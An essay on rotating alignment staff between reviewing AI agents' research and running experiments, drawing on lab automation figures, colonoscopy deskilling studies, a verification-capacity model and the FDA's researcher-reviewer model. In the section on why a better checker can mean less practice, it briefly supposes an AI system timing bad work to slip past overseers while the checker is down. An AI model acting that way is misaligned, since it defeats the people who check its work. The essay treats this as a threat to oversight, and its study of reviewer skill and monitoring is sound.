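# Rotating alignment staff between oversight and hands-on experiments

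## What alignment staff do as AI takes over the experiments

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to detect when they do not. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train a language model in a particular way, put it in situations that might lead it to misbehave, and count how often it does. AI companies such as Anthropic (maker of Claude) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) employ people to do this, as do universities, nonprofit institutes and a few governments.

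Until recently, the person who thought of an experiment usually ran it too. By late 2026, AI agents (language models that carry out long chains of actions on a computer) write most of the code at the leading companies and run a growing share of the experiments. Staff spend more time reading and judging the output. The worry is that people who stop doing a job may gradually get worse at judging it. One possible remedy is rotation, in which an organisation moves people who mainly review back to full-time experiments for a scheduled period, then returns them to reviewing.

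### One experiment from start to finish

The experiment below is fictional, but alignment researchers run many like it. Language models tend to agree with the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A model that correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia may change its answer if the user says they are fairly sure it is Sydney. Suppose a researcher suspects that a little extra training would fix this.

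She asks the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a user insisting on a particular wrong answer. She measures the flip rate, which is the share of questions answered correctly in the plain version that the model gets wrong under pressure. She then writes 2,000 short dialogues in which an assistant politely sticks to its answer, trains the model on them, and asks all the questions again. A small program reads the letter at the end of each answer and counts the results. Before training, the model gets 800 plain questions right and flips on 240 of them, a rate of 30%. After training, it gets 800 right again and flips on 96, or 12%. She reports this as a success.

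Most of the measured improvement is an error. Training also made the model's answers longer, and a length limit cut off 120 of the 800 answers before they reached a final letter. The counting program treated answers with no letter as ones where the model had held firm. Reading those 120 answers shows that the model had already conceded the point in 100 of them. The model therefore flipped 196 times, a rate of 24.5%, and the improvement shrinks from 18 percentage points to 5.5.

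In 2023 the researcher did all of this herself, perhaps with a chatbot's help on the code. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), researchers identified coding and debugging as the tasks AI could speed up most. The table compares the 2023 version of the experiment with a plausible late-2026 version at a company where agents do most of the work.

| Phase | 2023 | Late 2026 |
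|---|---|---|
| Decide | Researcher picks the question | Researcher picks the question |
| Design | Researcher works out the two conditions and the flip rate | Researcher states the aim, agent drafts the details |
| Build | Researcher writes the code and the dialogues | Agent writes both |
| Run | Researcher starts the training run, watches it and fixes faults | Agent does this, and asks for help if it gets stuck |
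| Analyze | Researcher counts, plots and reads answers | Agent counts and plots, researcher questions the summary |
| Communicate | Researcher writes the report | Agent drafts it, researcher edits and approves |

The six phases come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used them to sort the output of the company's coding agents. Output in every phase grew between January and August 2026. Code was the largest category in January, and technical help and run monitoring then grew notably, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The sycophancy experiment is about as large as those multi-day tasks.

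The agents still need a lot of steering. In the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. But people are clearly doing less of the debugging. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers with broken experiments, but attendance declined during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

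In 2023 the researcher would probably have found the cut-off answers by accident, because she had to look at raw output to check whether her program worked. An agent may catch them too, quite possibly faster. If it doesn't, the person who approves the report sees a chart with bars at 30 and 12, which doesn't show that any answers were cut off.

### How far the shift has gone

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. As of August, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, and AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of it, according to a Reuters story on KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work Anthropic measured.

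Those verbs have definitions. They belong to a scale from 0 to 5 in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and rates how far AI has automated each:

- 0, not used: AI adds nothing.
- 1, marginal: AI is handy now and then for a lookup or for polishing a write-up, but the work goes on as before.
- 2, assists: AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, and a human mostly drives and reviews everything.
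- 3, collaborates: AI does large chunks under close direction, and a human still makes the calls and joins the pieces together.
- 4, leads: AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.
- 5, autonomous: AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement.

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for alignment staff, because a person who had to understand the pieces well enough to fit them together becomes a supervisor. Subtracting one Anthropic figure from the other leaves roughly two thirds of the work at level 3, so in August 2026 most of the company's research still needed a person to fit the pieces together. That may not last, since the share at level 4 or above was 1% in March, according to Reuters, and under 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*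 (2026).

The 26% is a rough estimate. According to IT之家, Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorting them into a tree of 542 task types. Claude then investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. A Claude model was therefore grading the contribution of Claude models, and the scale's inventors call it quite subjective. A true figure of 20% or 35% would not be surprising. Grading noise is less likely to explain the rise from about 1% in half a year.

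The index also covers all of Anthropic's AI research, most of which is about making models more capable. Alignment work might be more automated than average, or less so. The only hint comes from the company's computing figures, which KSL also reports. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of research computing, but 12% of the computing for research that AI carried out. That suggests safety researchers hand over at least as much to agents as their colleagues do. But the figures cover one week at one company, and computing power is a poor measure of work that often needs little of it.

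Hours worked show a similar pattern. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) puts interactive agent hours at six times employees' hours by August. The two companies may well count differently, and an agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's.

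METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, made the newest assessment, examining Anthropic from August to October. By Globaia's summary, METR thinks that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the speedup. Most of that comes from AI helping researchers, and AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

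*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a personal statement on AI risk by Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam adds that human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of research that models drive. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, says staff have no real choice but to have a second copy of the model read what the first one wrote, and that people were still reading the code a generation or so of models ago. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and they realize how little they understand of their own recent work. These are three people with strong views, and nobody has surveyed their colleagues on the point. But the worry predates the latest agents, since some employees told Anthropic in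 2025 that they feared losing the deeper skills they needed to write and critique code.

### A reviewer's week and an experimenter's week

An oversight role mainly involves judging research produced by others, here mostly AI systems. Hands-on work means designing, running, debugging and interpreting experiments oneself. The two weeks sketched here are illustrations, and real jobs combine both kinds of work.

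The reviewer starts Monday with eleven finished reports in her queue, including the sycophancy result. She spends about an hour on each, asks the agents for extra plots, and sends two back. On Wednesday she reads records of agent activity that an automatic monitor has flagged, because there is too much activity to read it all. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and its after-the-fact monitoring flags around 100,000 transcripts a week. IT之家 reports that about 50 of those reach a human. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all the output of their agents. On Thursday she adjusts the monitor and the dashboard that sorts her queue, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". On Friday she argues in a meeting about which results deserve more computing power.

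The experimenter works on one experiment. On Monday he tries fifty questions on the model and reads all fifty answers. On Tuesday he notices that some answers stop mid-sentence and spends the afternoon finding out why. Wednesday's training run behaves oddly because a third of the dialogues are duplicates, so he reruns it on Thursday. By Friday he has half a result and has learned several new ways a flip rate can be misleading.

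The reviewer has handled about twenty times as many results as the experimenter, though that is a crude measure of their work. An organisation that takes her off the queue gives up that output. In exchange, she would learn the sort of thing the experimenter learned on Tuesday. She could have asked an agent to list every answer without a final letter, which takes a minute, but she would have had to think of asking.

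### Rotation, block and interval

A rotation is a scheduled full-time move from an oversight role to hands-on work and back. A block is the continuous period of hands-on work within a rotation. The interval is the time between the end of one block and the start of the next.

In a team of twelve, each person might review for nine months (the interval), run experiments for three (the block), and then repeat the cycle. If they start a month apart, nine people are reviewing at any moment and three are running experiments. Each month one reviewer leaves the queue and another returns, so someone has to hand over unfinished work twelve times a year.

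The length of each block of experiments and the interval between blocks can change while the total amount of practice stays the same. Staff could do three months of experiments after every nine months of reviewing, three weeks after every nine weeks, or a day and a quarter every week, though the last is a split role rather than a rotation. Each arrangement gives about thirteen weeks of hands-on work a year, but their effects could be quite different. A day and a quarter is hardly enough to see a training run through from start to finish, while nine months away from experiments may be long enough for the tools to change.

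*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) contains the closest published proposal to the nine-and-three schedule. It argues that overseeing AI agents erodes the abilities that oversight needs. Its remedies include "rotations", which move people between tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. It also proposes that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that someone still understands it well enough to check it. Combined, these two remedies come close to the nine-and-three schedule.

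But Mitchell and colleagues' proposal is for anyone who oversees AI agents, in any trade, and its one sentence on rotations doesn't say how long or how frequent they should be. The rotations also have two aims that call for different timetables. The first is to prevent fatigue, which builds up over hours, so a change of task after lunch might be enough. The second is to prevent what they call cognitive surrender, which they attribute to prolonged exposure to AI agents and which an afternoon on another task seems unlikely to cure. They also suggest planting known errors in agents' output and giving reviewers who miss one a break, a rotation or retraining. Under that rule, a reviewer who failed a test would go back to experiments regardless of the schedule.

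Their position paper reports no trial of the idea. Bodkin and colleagues address the same problem with comprehension audits, in which staff explain their work to independent auditors without AI help, but these audits have no real-world record yet either. There seems to be no published trial of rotation among alignment researchers. Some laboratories may already rotate staff informally, but outsiders can't learn from it without a published account. For now, the evidence has to come from other occupations, mainly in industry, medicine and the armed forces.

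## The argument for rotation, premise by premise

The case for rotating alignment staff rests on five claims:

1. People judge experiments better because they have run experiments.
2. Reviewing alone does not keep that ability up.
3. A limited block of hands-on work restores it, and the gain carries back into reviewing.
4. The gain is worth more than the lost reviewing time, and nothing cheaper does as well.
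5. Organisations will not keep up the practice unless somebody makes them.

An organisation could accept that skills fade and still reject rotation, because it doubts that three months of experiments would restore them or because it knows a cheaper fix. Those doubts are hard to answer, since the claims about restoring skills and about cost have the least evidence.

### Learning to judge by doing

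Much of what experimenters know never gets written down. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of scientists who can tell that data are suspiciously tidy, or that a curve looks wrong, but can't fully explain how they know. Journals also leave out most failures. The write-up of the sycophancy experiment probably wouldn't mention that cut-off answers wasted somebody's afternoon.

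Bisht and colleagues write about natural science and the limits of AI scientists, and they don't test human reviewers. One of their examples even counts against the premise. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished records of failed chemical syntheses, and its picks did better than those of experienced chemists. So people can record some of this knowledge if they make the effort. AI agents can log almost everything they do, and a reviewer might learn part of what a block of hands-on work would teach by studying an archive of failed alignment runs.

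A more basic objection is that judging and doing are different skills. The economist Li Gan has sorted 19,265 descriptions of work tasks by whether they involve execution (producing a first version) or evaluation (deciding whether it is correct and fit for use). Gan and Gan (2026), who describe this work in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, add that evaluation itself can involve several abilities. At academic conferences, for example, some people review papers while others reconcile conflicting reviews.

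But Gan's study classifies tasks and doesn't measure who is good at them. Two different tasks can still draw on the same experience. Running experiments is one way to learn which checks to ask for, but it may not be the only way. A reviewer who quickly found out about every error she missed could perhaps learn to judge well from reviewing alone. Few reviewers get that chance, because the errors they miss usually stay undiscovered.

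### What happened to the endoscopists

The worry that automation erodes the skills of the people who supervise it goes back at least to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues apply it to AI agents, and cite evidence that experienced developers who oversee coding agents tend to assume that code is correct once it passes its tests. But taking that shortcut doesn't show that they have lost any skill. The closest measurement of skill loss comes from medicine.

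In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that installed an AI aid in late 2021. The aid marks suspected growths on the screen. After installation, the centres used it on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

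The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was installed with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

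AI may not have caused the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the free slots from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible confounder. They also note that detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which could be regression to the mean. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

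The AI-assisted examinations are a further reason for doubt. Doctors using the aid found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. This is odd, because similar tools raised detection by about 8 percentage points in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that AI exposure had already lowered detection in the trials' comparison groups and so made the tools look better than they were. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed in the Polish study.

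The doctors had also kept practising. They did only 18% fewer unassisted examinations than before, plus 734 assisted ones in which they still handled the camera themselves. It would be surprising if decades of skill faded that fast after so small a change. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on an aid may become less motivated and less focused when it is off. If the aid did cause the drop, that is a better explanation than forgetting.

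The journal printed several responses. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors may be shifting their effort, for example from scanning each frame to exposing more of the bowel wall. They think this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend scheduled practice with the AI off. Levartovsky and Kopylov, who are mainly concerned about trainees, also want such sessions. In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say they designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field needs proper trials.

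Two later studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre from 2021 to 2023. Half the examination rooms had an AI aid, and detection held steady in the rooms without one. However, doctors may have improved for other reasons over those three years, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is a Norwegian follow-up trial. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI aid, then with one, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the aid and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less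 experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% and then 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as their first.

In the Norwegian study, experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The figure in the Polish study was 0.69. The two studies used different measures, but the Norwegian result makes a lasting loss of the size seen in Poland look unlikely.

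Alignment reviewers face a bigger change than any of these doctors did. An endoscopist with an AI aid still performs the whole examination, while a reviewer may stop running experiments. So these mostly reassuring results don't show that reviewers will keep their skills. Reviewing alone plausibly isn't enough to maintain them, but the colonoscopy studies don't establish that.

### Whether a block brings the skill back

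Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline could disappear some time after the aid is removed. That would be encouraging for rotation, since a period of unassisted work would then be enough to reverse the decline.

The Norwegian trial can't show a recovery, though, because nobody measured how well the doctors did without the aid during the months when they were using it. They may have got worse and then recovered, or they may never have got worse. The experienced doctors each did about 174 examinations in the last phase, on average around four months after their assisted ones, so worse performance in the first twenty or thirty would hardly change the average.

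The argument for rotation also assumes that the improvement lasts once the person goes back to reviewing. If the optimistic reading is right, and the Polish doctors did worse because they had become used to having an aid, the effect would presumably return with the aid. A reviewer could spend three months reading raw output, go back to a queue of agent summaries, and be skimming again by the end of the month. If she had instead forgotten how experiments go wrong, her hands-on block would probably need to be longer, but its benefits might last longer too. An organisation would therefore want to know whether its reviewers have developed a habit of skimming or forgotten how experiments fail before it sets a timetable.

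The argument also assumes that running experiments makes someone a better reviewer. The colonoscopy results above don't test whether practising one task improves performance on another, because they all compare people on the same task, with and without help. Gan and Gan conclude that existing evidence doesn't establish whether a change in practice itself alters later unaided detection, or how long training takes to restore it.

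A block may also include fewer experiments than its length suggests. The experimenter described earlier had half a result after a week. At that rate, a reviewer would complete about six experiments in three months. She would learn a lot about the faults that happened to occur in those six, and would have to generalise from them to the hundreds of reports she had to review.

### What it costs and what else might work

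Under the nine-and-three schedule, a team reads a quarter fewer reports. Suppose the unread reports go unchecked and errors are equally common in all reports. For the team to catch as many errors as before, the share that reviewers catch in the reports they read would have to rise by a third, for example from 45% to 60%. Reversing the entire Polish decline, from 22.4% back to 28.4%, would be an improvement of only 27%.

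This calculation understates the case for rotation, because a sensible team would skip the safest reports first and the experiments would have some value of their own. Shorter absences also require less improvement. With one month of experiments a year, reviewers would have to improve by only 9% to make up for the lost time. But an organisation can't know whether it is gaining or losing from rotation unless it can estimate roughly how much better its reviewers become.

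Some remedies, such as targeted training, take much less time. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues in which medical simulation with deliberate practice beat traditional clinical training for specific skills. A two-day exercise built around a broken experiment might teach the lesson about cut-off answers more reliably than waiting three months for such a failure to occur.

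An organisation can also cope with a broken automated checker by postponing decisions, keeping a second independent checker, bringing in outside experts, or having staff judge work more suspiciously. In one of Gan and Gan's simulations, staff catch 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails. If they are willing to send back 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% without any extra skill. Gan and Gan write that with enough of these options, the necessary human reserve could be small or even zero. Most alignment results can wait a week, so such measures are a serious alternative to rotation.

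All of these emergency measures depend on someone noticing that the checker has failed. In the sycophancy experiment, the counting program ran normally and produced a tidy chart, so nobody would have had a reason to postpone anything. Planting known errors in reports is similarly limited, because it tests only for mistakes that somebody thought to plant. The advantage of hands-on work over less demanding methods, if it has one, is probably that it prepares people for errors nobody anticipated, but that benefit is also the hardest to measure.

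### Why a better checker can mean less practice

Gan and Gan study verification capacity, the ability of an organisation's people to detect a specified error without the usual automated checker. They argue that even a far-sighted organisation may let practice lapse as its tools improve.

In their model, the evidence that something is wrong comes from three sources: what anyone could see without special training, what skilled staff can see, and what the checker reports. The three add up. With the numbers from their illustration, the chance of catching an error is

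Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645)

where K is staff skill, G is the strength of the checker, and 0.25 is the evidence available to anyone. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability, and the 1.645 means that staff wrongly reject 5% of sound work.

For staff with a skill of 0.48, one more unit of skill raises detection from 53% to 64% if the checker is weak (G = 2.25). If the checker is strong (G = 16), the same unit raises detection only from 99.3% to 99.5%, which is hardly worthwhile. If the checker is not working (G = 0), the extra unit becomes valuable, raising detection from 21% to 37%.

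Maintaining skill costs money every period, because 15% of it fades and the organisation has to replace it. A working checker has only a 3% chance of failing in the next period. The organisation weighs the cost of skill against its expected benefit, and maintains less skill when its checker is better. The table shows what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time.

| Checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
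|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The better checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works, but lowers it from 75.0% to 21.5% at the moment it fails. These figures come from a model with illustrative parameters, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation. The quick recovery in the last column is partly due to the model's assumption that training starts to help after a single period.

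The result holds only if a better checker reduces the number of errors that an extra unit of skill prevents. In the model, this is true whenever staff wrongly reject more than about 2.3% of sound work. It is also true at any rejection rate if the checker, using only evidence available to anyone, catches at least half the errors. But some tools make experts more valuable. For example, an agent that can list every cut-off answer in a minute is most useful to someone who thinks to ask for the list. If alignment tools mostly work like that, better tools could give organisations a reason to keep more skill, which would reverse the argument.

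The organisation with the strong checker is also not making a mistake by its own standards. The model counts all the harm the organisation's errors cause, and it still does better overall than the organisation with the weak checker. Over the long run it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0%, even though it misses more during breakdowns (41.3% against 23.0%). The model therefore supports the claim that organisations will drop the practice, but doesn't show that anyone should stop them.

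There are two possible reasons to do so. First, an organisation may not bear all the harm it causes. In the model, an organisation that has the medium checker and bears only 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% if it bore all the harm. An AI company would probably bear only part of the damage from a badly wrong alignment result.

Second, errors may not occur at random. An AI system that was trying to get bad work past its overseers would do it when the checker was down. At the start of a breakdown, the organisation with the strong checker misses 78.5% of errors. Gan and Gan don't model a system that times its errors, but they point out that a fixed minimum standard, unlike a policy based on average losses, holds no matter when a breakdown comes.

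Such a standard could be fairly cheap. Requiring the organisation with the strong checker to be able to catch at least half of errors during any breakdown raises its costs by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 in the model's units. That is still much less than the 1.203 for an organisation with the medium checker. But the model assumes that the first bit of training costs much less than practice, so an organisation would use training first and add practice only when it needed more skill. Even a binding standard might therefore not lead to much rotation.

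There is little evidence from real organisations. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, a government auditor found that the regulator was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so. This suggests that encouragement achieves little without measurement, though it doesn't show that the airlines ignored the advice.

### If AI can do the checking

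One objection to this argument is that AI will soon review research better than people do, and that reviewers' fading skills would then matter little.

For some work this is already reasonable. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes tasks by how easily someone can verify the outcome. A computer can check a formal proof, so it doesn't matter much who wrote it. Open-ended research is at the other end of the paper's scale and needs either a highly trusted worker or expensive, labour-intensive oversight. Most alignment experiments are closer to that end, because the hard question is usually whether the report interprets the measurement correctly.

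*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six current models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI's work and found that none met the standard the group expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem if they are used as reviewers.

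However, models are improving quickly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in late October that the best models averaged 65%. Three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. A reply that relies only on the weaknesses of current models may soon be out of date.

A more durable problem is that the checker and the work can share a fault. Gan and Gan describe a reviewer and a second model that both rely on the same incorrect reference material. In alignment research, the agent that runs the experiment, the model that checks it and the model under study may all come from the same company, perhaps from the same training process. People have blind spots too, but probably different ones. This is a reason to keep some people who can check the work independently, though perhaps far fewer than review it today.

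### If human skill matters only briefly

The remaining objection is about time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the forecast could easily be off by a year or more.

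If they are right, rotation has little time to be useful. A team of twelve that started the nine-and-three schedule in January 2027 would not send its last member on a first block until December, when the skill the block was meant to restore might no longer be needed.

One reply is that human judgement matters most in the short period before AI takes over research, because that is when organisations decide whether to trust the systems that will replace their researchers. This is a good argument for having skilled reviewers in 2027, but a weaker one for rotation, because many of those reviewers were running their own experiments until recently and may still remember how. A team that expects the takeover in 2027 can keep them on review if their skill lasts two years without practice, but should start rotating them soon, in short blocks, if it fades in six months. Recent hires who have never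 run an experiment by hand need to learn the job for the first time.

The forecast also leaves a good chance that human reviewers will still matter in 2028 and beyond. A team can cancel an unnecessary rotation schedule in an afternoon, but rebuilding lost skill takes longer. So uncertainty about timelines favours a small trial over a full programme or none. One month of experiments a year would take up a twelfth of the team's reviewing time.

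## Rotation, split roles and refresher training compared

A reviewer could spend about a twelfth of her time on experiments by doing them for a month each year, which is a rotation, or for an afternoon each week, which is a split role. With refresher training, she would do no experiments and take a course if she ever went back to them. The three plans rest on different assumptions about how people keep a skill.

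### Definitions and hard cases

Rotation relies on a reviewer's skill fading slowly enough to last between full-time blocks, and on each block restoring what she has lost.

In a split role, staff do both oversight and hands-on work every week instead of moving between posts. This assumes that small amounts of regular practice keep the skill from fading, and that someone can run real experiments part-time.

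Refresher training is retraining after a long absence from hands-on work, usually just before a return to it. Air forces give it to pilots coming back from desk jobs. It depends on people being able to lose the skill safely for a while, because they relearn it quickly and the organisation knows when it will need them. It fits alignment reviewers badly because they need their knowledge of experiments while they are reviewing, whereas pilots don't need to fly well until they are back in the cockpit. For reviewers, refresher training would have to mean a course with no return to experiments afterwards, such as the two-day exercise suggested earlier.

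Some arrangements are harder to classify:

- A reviewer reruns one experiment from her queue every Friday. She does it weekly and never leaves her post, so this is a split role with a fifth of her time on experiments. She gets little practice in design, though, because somebody else has already decided what to measure.
- A reviewer moves to experiments for three months but keeps answering urgent questions about her old queue. Officially she is on rotation. If the questions take a day or two every week, she is really in a split role that nobody planned.
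- A researcher joins the oversight team for a single project and then goes back to experiments. This is a secondment, since nobody has scheduled a second spell of oversight. An organisation that filled all its oversight posts this way would still solve the problem, because every reviewer would have come recently from experiments.
- A reviewer misses a planted error, and her manager sends her to run experiments for a month. The test result triggered the move, so it is closer to refresher training than to rotation. It also comes only after the organisation has discovered the gap.

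The same amount of practice can feel very different in a rotation and in a split role. In a three-month rotation, a reviewer finishes an experiment about every two weeks. In a split role with a day and a quarter of experiments a week, each one takes eight weeks, so if she discovers that a third of her training dialogues are duplicates, she may already have forgotten how she made them. But in a split role, a long training run can finish while she is reviewing, and she can use what she learned on Friday in the report she reads on Monday.

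### The FDA's researcher-reviewers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used a split role for more than 75 years. Many scientists at its Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, which regulates vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies, both run laboratory research and review companies' applications. The FDA calls them researcher-reviewers, and its *Science & Research (Biologics)* describes the model as a foundation of how the centre works.

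A researcher-reviewer examines how a company makes its product and tests its quality, which is the part of the application closest to laboratory work. For example, someone who develops methods for detecting stray viruses might check how a manufacturer keeps them out of a vaccine. Other members of the review team assess the clinical trials, toxicology and statistics.

Laboratory heads and their staff at CBER spend up to about 50% of their time on reviewing, according to *Overview of CBER Research Programs* by Karen Elkins, then the centre's associate director for science. FDA's *CBER’s Research Scientists* counts about 450 research scientists, most of whom do both research and review, in groups led by 65 principal investigators. That headcount appears beside output figures for 2023, so it may predate the staff cuts of 2025. Researcher-reviewers made up about 20% of the centre's staff in 2016,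 by FDA figures, so the centre has not needed everyone to have a laboratory.

The main rationale is close to the argument for rotation. Elkins's *Overview of CBER Research and Site Visits* lists among the benefits a "hands-on, state-of-the-art understanding" of the techniques that produce the data in applications. Elkins also notes that research helps the centre recruit and keep highly trained scientists, which could justify the arrangement even if laboratory work taught reviewers nothing. The same might be true at an AI company if its best alignment researchers would resign rather than review reports full-time.

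A panel of outside scientists examined the centre's research for the FDA Science Board's *Review of the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) Research Programs* (2017). The review calls the researcher-reviewer model "extraordinarily effective" but warns that scientific duties are likely to be among the first to suffer when priorities compete. The panel recommended that the centre consider "protected time" for research and sabbaticals in university laboratories. A sabbatical is a full-time block away from reviewing, so the panel was suggesting adding something like a rotation to a split role it already admired.

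The panel's praise is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the panel was mainly assessing the research programme. It held teleconferences, visited the site and interviewed staff, but it didn't compare the errors that researcher-reviewers miss with those missed by reviewers who have no laboratory. Outside experts also visit the centre's laboratories every four years, but they mostly judge the quality of the science. The FDA's experience is good evidence that an organisation can combine the two jobs for decades, but much weaker evidence that combining them makes anyone a better reviewer.

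The panel also noted a possible drawback of hands-on expertise. It told the vaccines office to be open to new techniques from outside even when its own researchers couldn't perform the tests themselves. An alignment reviewer might similarly distrust a sound method because she had never used it.

### The dispute over slow reviews

Scientists who spend half their week in a laboratory have less time for applications, so research may slow review. This concern mattered in September 2002, when the FDA announced that it would move antibodies and other therapeutic proteins from its biologics centre to its drugs centre. The products moved on 30 June 2003 and staff followed on 1 October, according to FDA's *Transfer of Therapeutic Biological Products*. Of the 213 posts in the biologics centre's therapeutics office, 63 stayed in that centre for work on cell and gene therapies.

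The official reason for the move was to group similar products together. Lester Crawford, the deputy commissioner who ordered it, also hoped to speed up reviews, BioWorld reported. Manufacturers had complained that the biologics centre took much longer than the drugs centre to approve standard new therapies and too often failed to approve them in the first round of review. BioCentury's *Avoiding collateral damage* (2002) cited the drugs centre's reputation for moving faster as a reason for optimism.

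These complaints didn't necessarily concern research. Pharmaceutical Executive (2002) linked the failures in the first round to problems in agreeing development plans with companies. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Faces New Leadership and Major Changes* (2002), some manufacturers said privately that they had only wanted better management and systems and had never envisioned such a large reorganisation. Members of Congress made nearly the opposite complaint about the cancer drug Erbitux, criticising the centre for letting the company file an application based on an apparently inadequate development programme.

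Defenders of the centre disputed the premise. Jay Siegel, who ran its therapeutics office, said his approval times compared favourably with those for other drugs, and that the FDA had never had to recall a therapy approved by his office for safety reasons. Pink Sheet's *CBER/CDER Reorganization Will Lengthen Reviews, Ex-FDAer Warns HHS* reported a former division director's argument that the transfer could even lengthen reviews, because staff would do less research. Several biotechnology companies also urged the FDA to reconsider, and some mentioned the future of its in-house research in their letters. Their concern is more persuasive than that of staff defending their own laboratories, because the companies stood to gain from faster reviews.

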